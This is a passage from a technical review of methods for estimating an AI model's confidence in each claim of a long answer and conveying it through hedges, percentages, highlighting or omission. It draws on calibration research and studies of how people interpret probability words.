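The second premise is weaker, because leaving out one claim is much less drastic than refusing a question. An assistant that omits the medal still tells the user who the botanist was. Better detectors also let an assistant remove errors while losing fewer correct details. Obeso and colleagues' best probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of the invented details when set to wrongly flag 10% of the well-supported ones. In an answer with 36 details, nine of them wrong, it would flag six or seven of the errors and about three of the 27 correct details.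 Deleting everything it flagged would cut the error rate from 25% to about 9% and lose only a tenth of the correct details.

That estimate may be too optimistic. The labels came from an AI system with web search. In a separate check, the system missed about a fifth of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Even so, leaving out a doubtful claim is a stronger alternative to hedging in a long answer than in a short one. Hedging also does less harm in a long answer, because "I think" beside a birth year doesn't cast doubt on the other claims.

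Faithfulness is harder to define for long answers. The 2024 paper lowers the confidence assigned to a claim only when a repeated answer contradicts it. This works for "When was she born?", because every repeated answer gives a year. The medal appears in six of twenty biographies. If the other fourteen don't mention medals, they don't contradict it, so the model's confidence in the medal would be 1.00 instead of 0.30, and a faithful assistant would state it flatly. Liu and Cohan dropped the earlier method's assumption that every repeated answer makes the same claims in the same order, but they also count only contradictions. Before an assistant can be faithful to its confidence in the medal, a developer has to decide whether leaving a claim out counts as doubt.

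### Do users care about the model's state?

The obvious objection to faithful uncertainty is that the curator wants to know when the botanist was born, not whether the model would say 1841 again. Yona and colleagues reply that a faithful hedge has a clear meaning. "I am confident" means that the model would probably repeat the answer, and users can act on that even when the answer is wrong. They call the remaining confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only expanding the model's knowledge can fix them. To critics who fear that faithful hedging would divert effort from accuracy, they reply that it complements the work of expanding the model's knowledge.

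The reply is only partly convincing. Repetition is useful to the curator only because repeated answers are more often true, and this doesn't hold for the errors that a faithful assistant states without a hedge. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that larger models may still make these errors, at least for the Qwen and Llama models they tested.

An assistant can also get evidence of an honest mistake without the model learning anything new. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model to one on Llama 3.1 8B, discrimination for self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. If the assistant hedged 1841 because a second model disagreed, the hedge would help the curator but lower the faithfulness score.

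The 2024 paper gives two reasons for preferring faithfulness anyway. One is that calibration is too demanding, because a model that can't tell its true claims from its false ones would have to hedge them all equally, which is useless. But faithful hedges wouldn't help the reader in that case either. A perfectly faithful hedge separates true claims from false ones only as well as the model's intrinsic confidence does, so the hedges would vary from claim to claim in ways unrelated to the truth.

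The other reason to report the model's own confidence is honesty. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident of it. If calibration made the model say "I'm really not sure", it would misrepresent its own confidence. This is a fair point about wording, but an assistant can report both, as in "I consistently recall 1841, but my dates for little-known people are often wrong." That is too long to repeat for every claim, so in most sentences the assistant has to choose. The chance that the answer is true is more useful to someone who will act on it.

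The choice often doesn't affect which claims a reader checks first. A developer can adjust intrinsic confidence to match measured accuracy, so that unanimous dates get 0.80 instead of 1.00, while keeping the claims in the same order. The order changes only when the developer adds other evidence, such as a search result or a second model that gives the year as 1847.

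## Estimating confidence for each claim

So far, the botanist's confidence figures have come from counting how often the model repeats each claim in fresh answers. An assistant that does this automatically has to split its answer into claims, score each one and match each score to the words it applies to. A mistake at any of these steps can put a hedge on the wrong claim.

### Splitting the answer

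Developers usually have a language model split the answer into claims. Bouchard and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash four examples and told it to write one fact per line, with the subject's name in place of pronouns. It produced about 22 to 32 claims per answer, or roughly five per sentence. Two of the researchers then checked 410 claims against the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. The model also left out three claims that the answers had made.

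Lost context is rare by that count, but it can make a confidence score wrong. If the splitter turns a sentence about Edinburgh into "She taught there", a program that checks the claim against other answers might count any teaching job as support.

Confidence is harder to estimate for claims that depend on each other. One of the examples given to Gemini splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into three nested claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If only the year were wrong, only the third claim would be false, but if he had never been the Command Module Pilot, all three would be. The claim about the botanist's medal could be split into "She won a medal" and "She won a medal in 1889", and the assistant might then hedge only the year. If the model has confused her with someone else,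 the claims about the mosses, the flora and the job in Edinburgh could all be wrong together, although a program would score them separately.

### Counting support in fresh answers

*LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of the counting method for long answers. It samples several answers to the same question and splits each one into sentences. A small language model then estimates how likely each of the other answers is to support or contradict each sentence. The score is support ÷ (support + contradiction), averaged over sentences and answers to give one uncertainty figure per question. LUQ-Atomic scores claims instead of sentences, and LUQ-Pair compares each sentence only with its closest match in the other answer. Both variants worked better than the original.

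Bouchard and colleagues use a simpler formula for each claim. With *m* fresh answers,

confidence in a claim = (1/*m*) × the sum, over the fresh answers, of the probability that the answer supports the claim.

Suppose the assistant samples ten new answers about the botanist. Six give her birth year as 1841, two give 1847, and two don't give a year. Only three of the ten mention the medal. The table shows the results of applying four formulas to these counts. It assumes that the judging model is always fully confident, except that LUQ's ratio is one half when an answer doesn't mention the claim.

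| Formula | Born in 1841 | Won a medal in 1889 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that support the claim | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| LUQ's ratio, averaged over all answers | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Share that support it, among answers that take a position | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Share of all answers that don't contradict it | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last two formulas make the claim about the medal look certain because they don't count answers that omit it as a sign of doubt. The definition of faithful uncertainty doesn't specify how to treat such omissions in long answers.

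The evidence suggests that counting silence as doubt works better for finding errors. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the first and third formulas on biographies by Llama 3 8B. Counting silence against a claim raised discrimination from 0.64 to 0.83 and reduced the average calibration error from 37 points to 10. Bouchard and colleagues compared the first formula with the other two on five models and two sets of questions, and the first did better in all ten combinations.

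Counting can give a true detail low confidence because models sometimes leave out minor details. The claim about the botanist's letter to Darwin, for example, is true but has a confidence of only 0.45. Counting therefore measures how prominent a detail is as well as how sure the model is of it. In the *Atomic Calibration* tests, confidence from counting was lowest in the middle of answers, where the specific details tend to be. *Atomic Calibration* attributes this to models opening and closing with general statements, such as that someone "is famous", and repeating them in almost every answer. An assistant that hedged by counting alone would state such filler plainly and hedge more of the details.

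Across the five models that Bouchard and colleagues tested, discrimination for the simple formula ranged from 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and from 0.67 to 0.72 on questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. A more elaborate method, which links claims and answers in a network and rates well-connected claims higher, did better in several tests, but never by more than 0.01.

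Using three fresh answers instead of one raised discrimination by about 0.05 to 0.07, and using more than five added almost nothing. Five answers are enough to rank a large set of claims about as well as the method can, but the confidence estimate for any one claim is still rough. An estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with five answers and about 11 with twenty.

Counting may also work less well on more accurate models, though not on every task. GPT-4o made the fewest errors on the biographies but had the lowest discrimination of the five models, at 0.72. Fan and colleagues got 0.73 for GPT-4o, also the lowest among the models they compared. LUQ's scores tracked accuracy less closely for GPT-4 than for any of the five other models tested. This may be because a more accurate model repeats a larger share of the errors it makes. On the science and geography questions,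 however, GPT-4o was again the most accurate model and had the second-highest discrimination.

### Asking about each claim separately

Fresh answers can also agree because they share a false starting point. Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three said he was an architect. One of these also described his firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. The false profession still had a support score of 0.60, the same as the botanist's birth year. A language model generates each word to fit the text so far, so once it has written "architect", a firm and some awards are likely to follow.

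Fan and colleagues designed their method, IUQ, to catch details invented in this way. It tests each claim outside the biography:

1. The model writes five answers and splits them into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes up to three questions that the claim would answer.
3. It answers each question three times in a new session, without seeing the biography.
4. It estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the biography.
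5. The program lowers the claim's support score when the contradictions are large. Contradictions found for earlier claims also count, but less the further back they are.

When asked for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions at 50%, 100% and 100%, so the false profession lost most of its support. The 50% is odd because "architect" agreed with the biography, and it shows the risk of having a model grade its own consistency. One of the invented awards passed this check more easily, since naming a different architecture award doesn't rule it out. But that award already had a low score from counting, because only one of the five biographies supported it.

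The average contradiction is a rough, indirect measure of how much each model invents, because a model can invent the same detail twice, or write a true claim and then get the separate question wrong. On biographies it was 7% for GPT-4o, 18% for Llama 3.3 and 32% for Mistral Small. On better-known topics it was 3%, 4% and 9%. Fan and colleagues call the remainder "faithfulness", by which they mean agreement between a model's long answer and its separate short ones, not between wording and confidence.

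In tests on 50 people and 50 other topics, IUQ raised average discrimination from 0.833 to 0.864 on the biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on the other topics. To check where the gain came from, Fan and colleagues compared the separate answers with later claims in the text instead of earlier ones, and average discrimination on the biographies fell to about 0.846. A little over half of the gain on biographies therefore depended on checking against the earlier text, as one would expect if models invent details to fit what they have already written.

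The questions work much less well without the support counts. Bouchard and colleagues turned each claim into one question and measured how consistently the model answered it. The best version of this method scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and less than 0.60 on the other questions. Many claims are hard to turn into a good question. If the claim is that a botanist wrote to Darwin, "Whom did the botanist write to?" has many correct answers, so different replies wouldn't mean the claim was wrong, while "Did she write to Darwin?" gives the answer away. The method suits a claim about her birth year much better because only one answer can be right.

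### Token probabilities

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer can find the tokens that express a claim and combine their probabilities into a score. One common score, perplexity, is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, so it is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens.

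A word can have a low probability because other wordings would fit, even when the fact isn't in doubt. Suppose the model gives "1841" a probability of 0.60 and puts most of the rest on "1847". Suppose it also gives "studied" a probability of 0.60 before "mosses", with the rest on "collected" and "specialized in". Both words have a perplexity of 1.67, but only the first reflects doubt about a fact. A refinement called claim-conditioned probability tries to remove the uncertainty about wording by checking whether the likely alternatives would change the meaning.

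In tests by Fan and colleagues, perplexity had an average discrimination of 0.62 on biographies, and the refinement had 0.65. On the other topics they scored 0.55 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. An invented biography is also hard to detect with these scores, because each false detail can be a likely continuation of the one before. The method takes little extra computation, since the model has already computed the probabilities, but some companies don't release them, so Fan and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of this comparison.

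### Asking the model for a number

A developer can also show the model each claim and ask how likely it is to be true. Bouchard and colleagues gave models six phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". On biographies, this method's discrimination between true and false claims was between 0.59 and 0.69. For every model, it was lower than the discrimination from counting support.

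Stated confidence ratings can be well calibrated and still be poor at picking out errors. On a set of questions covering 38 topics, Llama 3 8B's ratings from 0 to 10 had an average calibration error of 3.5 points, against 8.5 for counting support. But the ratings were worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a discrimination score of 0.67 against 0.77 for counting. Most claims in that test were probably true, so a model could be roughly right on average by giving nearly everything a high rating.

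These ratings, which also come from *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, improved with model size. On biographies, the calibration error fell from 41.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to 11.4 for the 72-billion-parameter one, and discrimination rose from 0.64 to 0.72. Counting support had a discrimination of 0.84 with the smaller model and 0.83 with the larger, so size made almost no difference. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may rate their own claims better, particularly if developers train them to.

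Ratings and support counts also work well together. On questions about things people had mentioned in real chatbot conversations, the two methods had discrimination of 0.80 and 0.82 separately and 0.88 combined. The best combination was a weighted average that moves towards the lower figure when the two disagree. If *d* is the difference between them, the adjustment works out as

combined confidence = weighted average − γ*d*²,

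where γ is a small constant. If the count for 1841 is 0.60 and the model says 0.90, equal weights and a γ of 0.1 give 0.75 − 0.009, or about 0.74. Most of the benefit comes from averaging, since a plain weighted average already reached 0.87.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Sampling ten or twenty answers every time a user asks a question is slow. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained a probe that uses the model's internal activity during the writing of a single answer to predict what the result of sampling would be. Their main probe reads three of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B. It has 32 slots, each of which can output the start and end of a claim and an uncertainty score.

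For the training data, Qwen3-14B wrote a main answer and 20 samples for each of about 17,500 prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answers into claims, recorded their positions in the text, and judged whether each sample supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim. The training label was contradictions ÷ (supports + contradictions). From the ten fresh answers about the botanist, 1841 would get an uncertainty of 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The medal would get 0, because no answer contradicts it. The label formula is the third formula in the table above with the scale reversed, and it has the same weakness.

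SpanUQ's discrimination was between 0.91 and 0.94 on five models, but this isn't comparable with the other methods' figures because it measures how well the probe predicts labels from sampling, not labels of what is true. Most of the other methods in the comparison also gave one score to the whole answer, so they couldn't rank claims within it.

In a better test, five annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside sources and found 18.6% false. Removing the 20% that SpanUQ rated most uncertain lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%, so about 204 of the 400 removed claims were false. An assistant that hedged those 400 would flag about 55% of the errors. About half of its hedges would be on false claims, more than the one in five required under the decision rule's illustrative values.

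### Finding the words each score belongs to

After the other methods have scored a claim, the assistant still has to find the words that express it in the answer. The claim "The botanist was born in 1841" doesn't appear word for word in an answer that says "born in Scotland in 1841". The words "born" and "in 1841" express the claim, but "in Scotland" separates them, and "born" is also part of the birthplace claim.

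A program that gives each word a single label can't represent this kind of overlap. In the SpanUQ tests, a standard tagger of this type found 26% of the claims, and only 5% of the passages it marked matched a claim. Treating each sentence as one claim found 48%. SpanUQ found 97%, and 86% of the passages it proposed matched a claim. However, Zhang and colleagues required only a 30% overlap between the proposed and actual passages, so a highlight could count as correct and still cover part of a neighbouring claim.

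### Accuracy and cost

The table compares the methods on biographies. The amounts of work are for an answer with 25 claims. Methods that count support use ten fresh answers unless the table gives another number.

| Method | Extra work | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Counting support | 11 generations and 250 comparisons by a small model | 0.72–0.79 (Bouchard and colleagues); 0.73–0.90 (Fan and colleagues) |
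| Questions alone | About 176 generations | 0.62–0.65 (Bouchard and colleagues) |
| Support and questions (IUQ) | Five answers, then about two questions per claim with three replies each | 0.75–0.93 (Fan and colleagues) |
| Token probabilities | Splitting and matching the claims to tokens | 0.58–0.68 (Fan and colleagues) |
| Stated number | One short reply per claim | 0.59–0.69 (Bouchard and colleagues) |
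| SpanUQ probe | Less than 3% more time, after training | No comparable figure |

Counting support is the best default for a developer who can generate a few extra answers, and Bouchard and colleagues recommend it too. IUQ is more accurate but uses many more tokens, 47% more than the network method according to Fan and colleagues. Their baseline includes checking the claims against Wikipedia, which an assistant wouldn't do while estimating its own confidence. Without that step, IUQ uses about 81% more.

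Checking the claims takes much more computation than writing the extra answers. In the IUQ tests, writing five answers took about 1,300 tokens, while comparing all their claims with all five answers took about 136,000, because a large model did the comparing. An assistant that scores only the answer it shows the user would need roughly a fifth of the comparison tokens, and a small judging model would reduce the computation further.

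SpanUQ takes by far the least compute to run and is 10 to 20 times as fast as sampling. But it requires access to the model's internal activity and a separate probe for each model, which takes about three to nine hours to train on a GPU once the sampled answers are ready. A company can meet these requirements for its own assistant, but outside developers can't use SpanUQ if they can only send questions to the model.

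A developer also has to choose the confidence level below which the assistant hedges. Bouchard and colleagues tested whether a cutoff chosen on one set of questions worked on another. They used F1, a score that combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that are accepted. Using the cutoff on a different set of questions lowered F1 for claims by less than 0.03. However, the chosen cutoffs were probably accepting almost every claim, because the best F1 on the science and geography questions was about 0.84, and accepting every claim would have scored about 0.85. The test is therefore weak evidence about cutoffs strict enough to be useful for hedging. Switching to another method of scoring confidence lowered F1 more in some cases, so a developer who changes methods should choose the cutoff again.

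### Errors the model repeats

Counting support can't catch the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, such as a birth year of 1841 in every answer. IUQ's separate questions probably wouldn't help either, because the model would likely give 1841 again. They exposed Byrne's invented career because the model had no stable answer about his profession.

The annotators' check of SpanUQ's labels indicates how common such errors are. Of the 2,000 claims, 1,562 had an uncertainty label below 0.2. About 91 of those (5.8%) were false, which is a quarter of all the errors the annotators found. Zhang and colleagues use a broader group, with labels below 0.5, and describe the 8.6% that were false as errors the model repeats in every sample. That overstates the agreement, because up to half of the samples that mention a claim in this group can contradict it. Even a claim with a label of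 0 may be supported by only one sample, while the other 19 don't mention it. So at most a quarter of the errors were repeated in every sample.

A model's internal activity might indicate uncertainty about some of these claims even when its answers don't. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a reason to use probes, but SpanUQ trains its probe to treat a false claim as certain whenever the samples agree on it. Obeso and colleagues avoid this problem by training their probes on labels of what is true, although someone has to check the facts to make those labels.

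## Turning confidence into words, numbers and highlighting

Once an assistant has a confidence for each claim and words to express it, it still has to show that confidence to the reader. The table gives six ways to do this for the claims about the botanist's job in Edinburgh (C5, 0.70), her birth year (C6, 0.60) and her letter to Darwin (C7, 0.45).

| Form | The three claims in this form | What the reader learns |
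|---|---|---|
| Hedge in the sentence | "She was born, I think, in 1841. She probably taught in Edinburgh and may have written to Darwin." | Roughly how doubtful each claim is, if the reader understands the words as the assistant does |
| Percentage | "She was born in 1841 (60%). She taught in Edinburgh (70%) and wrote to Darwin (45%)." | The order of the claims and the gaps between them |
| Label after the sentence | "She was born in 1841. (Medium confidence.) She taught in Edinburgh. (Medium confidence.) She wrote to Darwin. (Low confidence.)" | The letter is the weakest claim |
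| Coloured text | "in 1841" and "taught in Edinburgh" in yellow, "wrote to Darwin" in orange | The same as the labels, plus the exact words in doubt, if the reader knows the colour code |
| Stated reason | "She was born in 1841, though I sometimes recall 1847. I don't always recall the job in Edinburgh or the letter to Darwin." | Why each claim is doubtful, but not how doubtful it is |
| Note at the end | "Please check her birth year, where she taught and the letter to Darwin." | Which claims to check, but not which to check first |

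Labels and colours hide the 10-point difference in confidence between the job and the birth year. This matters little here, because a difference that small is within the error of an estimate from twenty answers. Only the stated reason gives the reader the correct year. A developer can take the reason from the same fresh answers that produced the confidence estimate, since some of them gave 1847. The reason should come from evidence like this, because a model asked to explain its doubt could generate a plausible but unfounded one.

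When a curator copies one sentence onto a museum label, a hedge or percentage in that sentence goes with it, but colour disappears in plain text and a note at the end of the answer stays behind. Sherman Kent described a similar worry in US intelligence in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had to publish tables of guesses about another country's nuclear weapons, and it printed a caution across them in red in case someone separated them from the written warnings.

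### Which claim a hedge covers

The *scope* of a hedge is the part of the answer it applies to. In "She was probably born in Scotland in 1841", the hedge could apply to the place, the year or both. "She was born in Scotland, probably in 1841" limits the hedge to the year and leaves the birthplace, in which the assistant has 0.95 confidence, unhedged.

Scope is also unclear when one hedge covers two doubtful claims. A reader could take "She probably taught in Edinburgh and wrote to Darwin" to mean that each claim is probably true, or that both are true together. "Probably" fits the claim that she taught in Edinburgh, which has a probability of 0.70, but not the claim that she wrote to Darwin, which has a probability of 0.45. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.70 × 0.45, or about 0.32.

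Giving each claim its own hedge lets the reader see how certain each one is. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested readers on sentences from the panel's 2007 report. In one, the panel calls the late twentieth century "very likely" the Northern Hemisphere's warmest half-century for 500 years, and "likely" its warmest for 1,300 years or more. Each hedge comes directly before the claim it applies to, so the reader can see that the longer comparison is less certain.

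When a claim has two hedges, the reader has to guess whether the second lowers the odds. Kent worked out that if "we believe" and "likely" both mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Writers almost never intend this. They add "we believe" out of modesty, so Kent thought that only "likely" should count. An assistant creates the same ambiguity when it writes "I think she probably taught in Edinburgh."

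A general disclaimer at the end, such as "Some of these details may be wrong", applies to the whole answer. It casts as much doubt on the claim that she was a botanist (C1, 0.95) as on her birth year (C6, 0.60). Stronger wording only lowers the reader's trust in both.

### What probability words mean to people

Even a well-placed hedge fails if the reader understands it differently from the writer. Kent discovered this in 1951, after US intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the head of the State Department's planning staff had assumed much lower odds. When Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

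Kent and a colleague responded with a table of standard phrases. They first tried assigning numbers to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support, so they started again with five numerical bands. The last column shows where the claims about the botanist would fall.

| Kent's phrase | Probability | Claims about the botanist |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | Botanist, Scotland, mosses, flora |
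| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | Job in Edinburgh |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | Birth year, letter to Darwin |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | Medal |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | None |

Kent treated "we believe" as a synonym for "probable" and wanted "we think" to mean the same if it caught on. By that standard, "I think" slightly overstates confidence in the birth year and clearly overstates confidence in the letter. A phrase can also fit the odds but mislead readers about how much attention a possibility deserves. Kent noted that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but that calling it "improbable" makes it sound safe to ignore. "She probably didn't win a medal" and "She may have won a medal" could both describe a confidence of 0.30, but the second gives a reader more reason to check.

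The table never became official. Some of Kent's colleagues objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. In a companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured the vagueness directly in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They showed people probabilities as areas on a spinner and asked which ones a phrase described better. For each person and phrase, they worked out a function that gives each probability a score between 0 (the phrase doesn't apply at all) and 1 (it definitely applies). For one reader, "probable" might score 1 at 70%, 0.5 at 60% and 0 below 50%. The differences between people were large but stable.

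When people in the same project gave the lowest and highest probability a phrase could mean, the typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible" (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995). *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, the source of these figures, also describes an experiment in which 20 people used 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. In two other studies, recipients generally took a phrase to mean a probability closer to 50% than the sender had intended.

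Context changes the meaning too, even for people who work with an official definition. US weather forecasters are allowed to use "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30% to 50%. Yet on average they interpreted a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained as 39%, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot as 18%. People seem to adjust their interpretation to how common the event is. "May have" could therefore sound stronger before "taught in Edinburgh" than before "won a medal", because more botanists teach than win medals.

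In a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to receive other people's in numbers. An assistant's users are receiving its uncertainty, so this result counts against the Model Spec's preference for words. But the survey asked about uncertainty in general, and the students might not have wanted eight percentages in two sentences.

### Printing the number beside the word

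The climate panel defines its probability words as numerical ranges, so Budescu and colleagues could check whether readers understood them correctly. They had 223 volunteers read 13 sentences, mostly as the panel wrote them, and estimate the probability that the authors meant. One group saw only the words, another could also open the panel's definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word. Estimates fell outside the panel's definitions 53% of the time when the text had no ranges and 41% of the time when it did.

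| Phrase | Panel's definition | Median estimate, word only | Median estimate, word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". This may be partly because three of the six sentences that used these phrases contained a second negative, as in "unlikely that" something "will not" happen. Most readers put "very unlikely" above 10% even when the range was printed beside it.

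Access to the definitions helped only a little. Readers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each phrase could mean. Both fell within the panel's definition 13% of the time for readers without the definitions and 19% of the time for readers who could open them. Explaining an assistant's hedges on a help page would probably not help readers much.

Readers did give narrower ranges when the printed range was narrower. When the printed range for "likely" was only ten points wide, their own ranges averaged 19 points, compared with 32 under the panel's wider definition. An assistant could therefore write "probably (60–80%)" for the job in Edinburgh. If the estimate of 0.70 comes from twenty answers, that range covers about one standard error either side, so it is more honest than "70%" alone.

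The findings hold well beyond Illinois, where the volunteers lived. Budescu, Por and colleagues ran a similar study in 24 countries and 17 languages, reported in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. It collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, people interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the range beside each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's definitions.

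Budescu also proposed changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. With boundaries based on how Americans used the words, about 40% of Australian and British estimates fit the definitions, compared with 26% under the panel's own. Part of this gain is automatic, because the new ranges for the extreme phrases are wider and so include more estimates.

N. H. Ravindranath, one of the panel's authors, saw no reason to change the descriptions. He told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries understood them and that none had raised a serious objection. But people who misunderstand a word usually don't realize they have, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they understood.

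### How language models read the same words

An assistant that chooses its own hedges relies on its model's interpretation of them. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared how ten models and 94 people interpreted 14 uncertainty phrases. Each sentence gave a named speaker's belief about something nobody could check, such as whether her boss had two pets, and the people and models estimated how likely the speaker thought it was. Seven of the ten models matched people's most common answers better than the average person did. GPT-4's average for each phrase was typically within 5 points of the human average.

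The models' answers varied much less than people's, so asking one model how a hedge sounds gives little idea of how widely readers will disagree. The models' own knowledge also affected their estimates of the speaker's confidence. On average, the six best models gave the same phrases estimates 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference overall.

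This could distort tests that use a model in place of human readers. A model that knows the botanist was born in 1847 might treat "possibly born in 1841" as very doubtful, while a reader who doesn't know the date would think it much more likely. The hedge would then look more effective in the test than it is in practice.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 phrases shown on their own. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a model writes "possible" for an even chance, readers will therefore think the chance is lower.

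Some people take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50%, a split that the human average hides. "Possibly" is therefore a poor hedge for the letter to Darwin, where the assistant's confidence is 0.45. "There's about an even chance that she wrote to Darwin" is clumsier, but people and models agree closely on what "an even chance" means.

### Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration

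Choosing a phrase by its average meaning ignores how much readers disagree about it. Yeh and colleagues take this disagreement into account in a system called Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, or RALC. It stores a list of phrases with the spread of confidence that each one conveys, looks up those that fit an answer, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. If the answer were "She was born in 1841", the system would work like this:

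1. **Collect phrases in advance.** Language models suggest phrases ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Another model writes 20 sentences with each phrase, using neutral statements such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models then rate how confident each sentence sounds, three times each, which gives up to 180 ratings per phrase.
2. **Turn the ratings into a distribution.** The system fits a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α ÷ (α + β), is the typical rating. The sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when the ratings agree more.
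3. **Estimate confidence in the answer.** The model answers the question 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. If 12 give 1841, the confidence is Beta(12, 8), with a mean of 0.60.
4. **Correct the mean.** On questions with known answers, the system fits the formula μ′ = σ(*w* · logit(μ) + *b*). Here μ is the original mean, logit(μ) is ln(μ ÷ (1 − μ)), σ reverses the logit, and *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers. If the formula lowers 0.60 to 0.50, the distribution becomes Beta(10, 10), with the same concentration as before.
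5. **Retrieve phrases.** The system shortlists the 30 phrases with the closest means, then keeps the five whose whole distributions are most similar.
6. **Rewrite the answer.** A model receives the sentence and the five phrases with their distributions, and changes the tone while keeping the meaning. It might write, "There's roughly an even chance that she was born in 1841."

Matching whole distributions is less principled when the confidence comes from repeated answers, because concentration then means different things in the two distributions. For a phrase, it reflects how far the ratings agree, while for the birth year it is just the number of answers sampled. Sampling 100 answers instead of 20 would make the system favor phrases with more consistent ratings, even though nothing about the readers had changed.

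Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on multiple-choice questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives averages for five open models, with confidence estimated from repeated answers. "Prompted" means the model was only told to hedge when unsure.

| | Calibration error: original | Prompted | RALC | Discrimination: original | Prompted | RALC |
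|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

RALC cut the calibration error roughly in half but improved discrimination less. On SQuAD 2.0, the original answers sounded about 84% confident and were right 56% of the time. Making every answer sound less sure could remove much of that error without helping a reader find the wrong answers. The confidence estimates had a discrimination of only about 0.65 on each test, and better wording can't add information that the estimates lack.

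Yeh and colleagues also report better "faithfulness", in their own sense of a fit between readers' beliefs and the truth. They measure it by how much a reader's belief would change on learning whether the answer was right:

Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated belief ‖ original belief),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lower is better.

The same three small models rated the phrases and served as readers in these tests, so RALC may partly have learned to suit them. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on a separate benchmark, but their instructions included human ratings from the same source. Human readers might find the rewritten answers less well calibrated.

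RALC also worked only on answers of at most one sentence. For the full botanist answer, a developer would have to retrieve phrases for each claim and tell the rewriting model which words each phrase should cover. If the model then joined two sentences, "roughly an even chance" could apply to the job in Edinburgh as well as the letter, and a single rating of how confident the new sentence sounds might not reveal the mistake.

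## Leaving a claim out or making it less specific

An assistant can leave out a doubtful claim or make it less specific, instead of keeping it and marking it with a hedge, percentage or colour. If it doubts the botanist's birth year, it can delete the year or replace "born in 1841" with "born in the 1840s". If four of the twenty fresh answers give 1847, the decade has a confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the exact year. The vaguer version can't be less likely than the original, because it is true whenever the original is.

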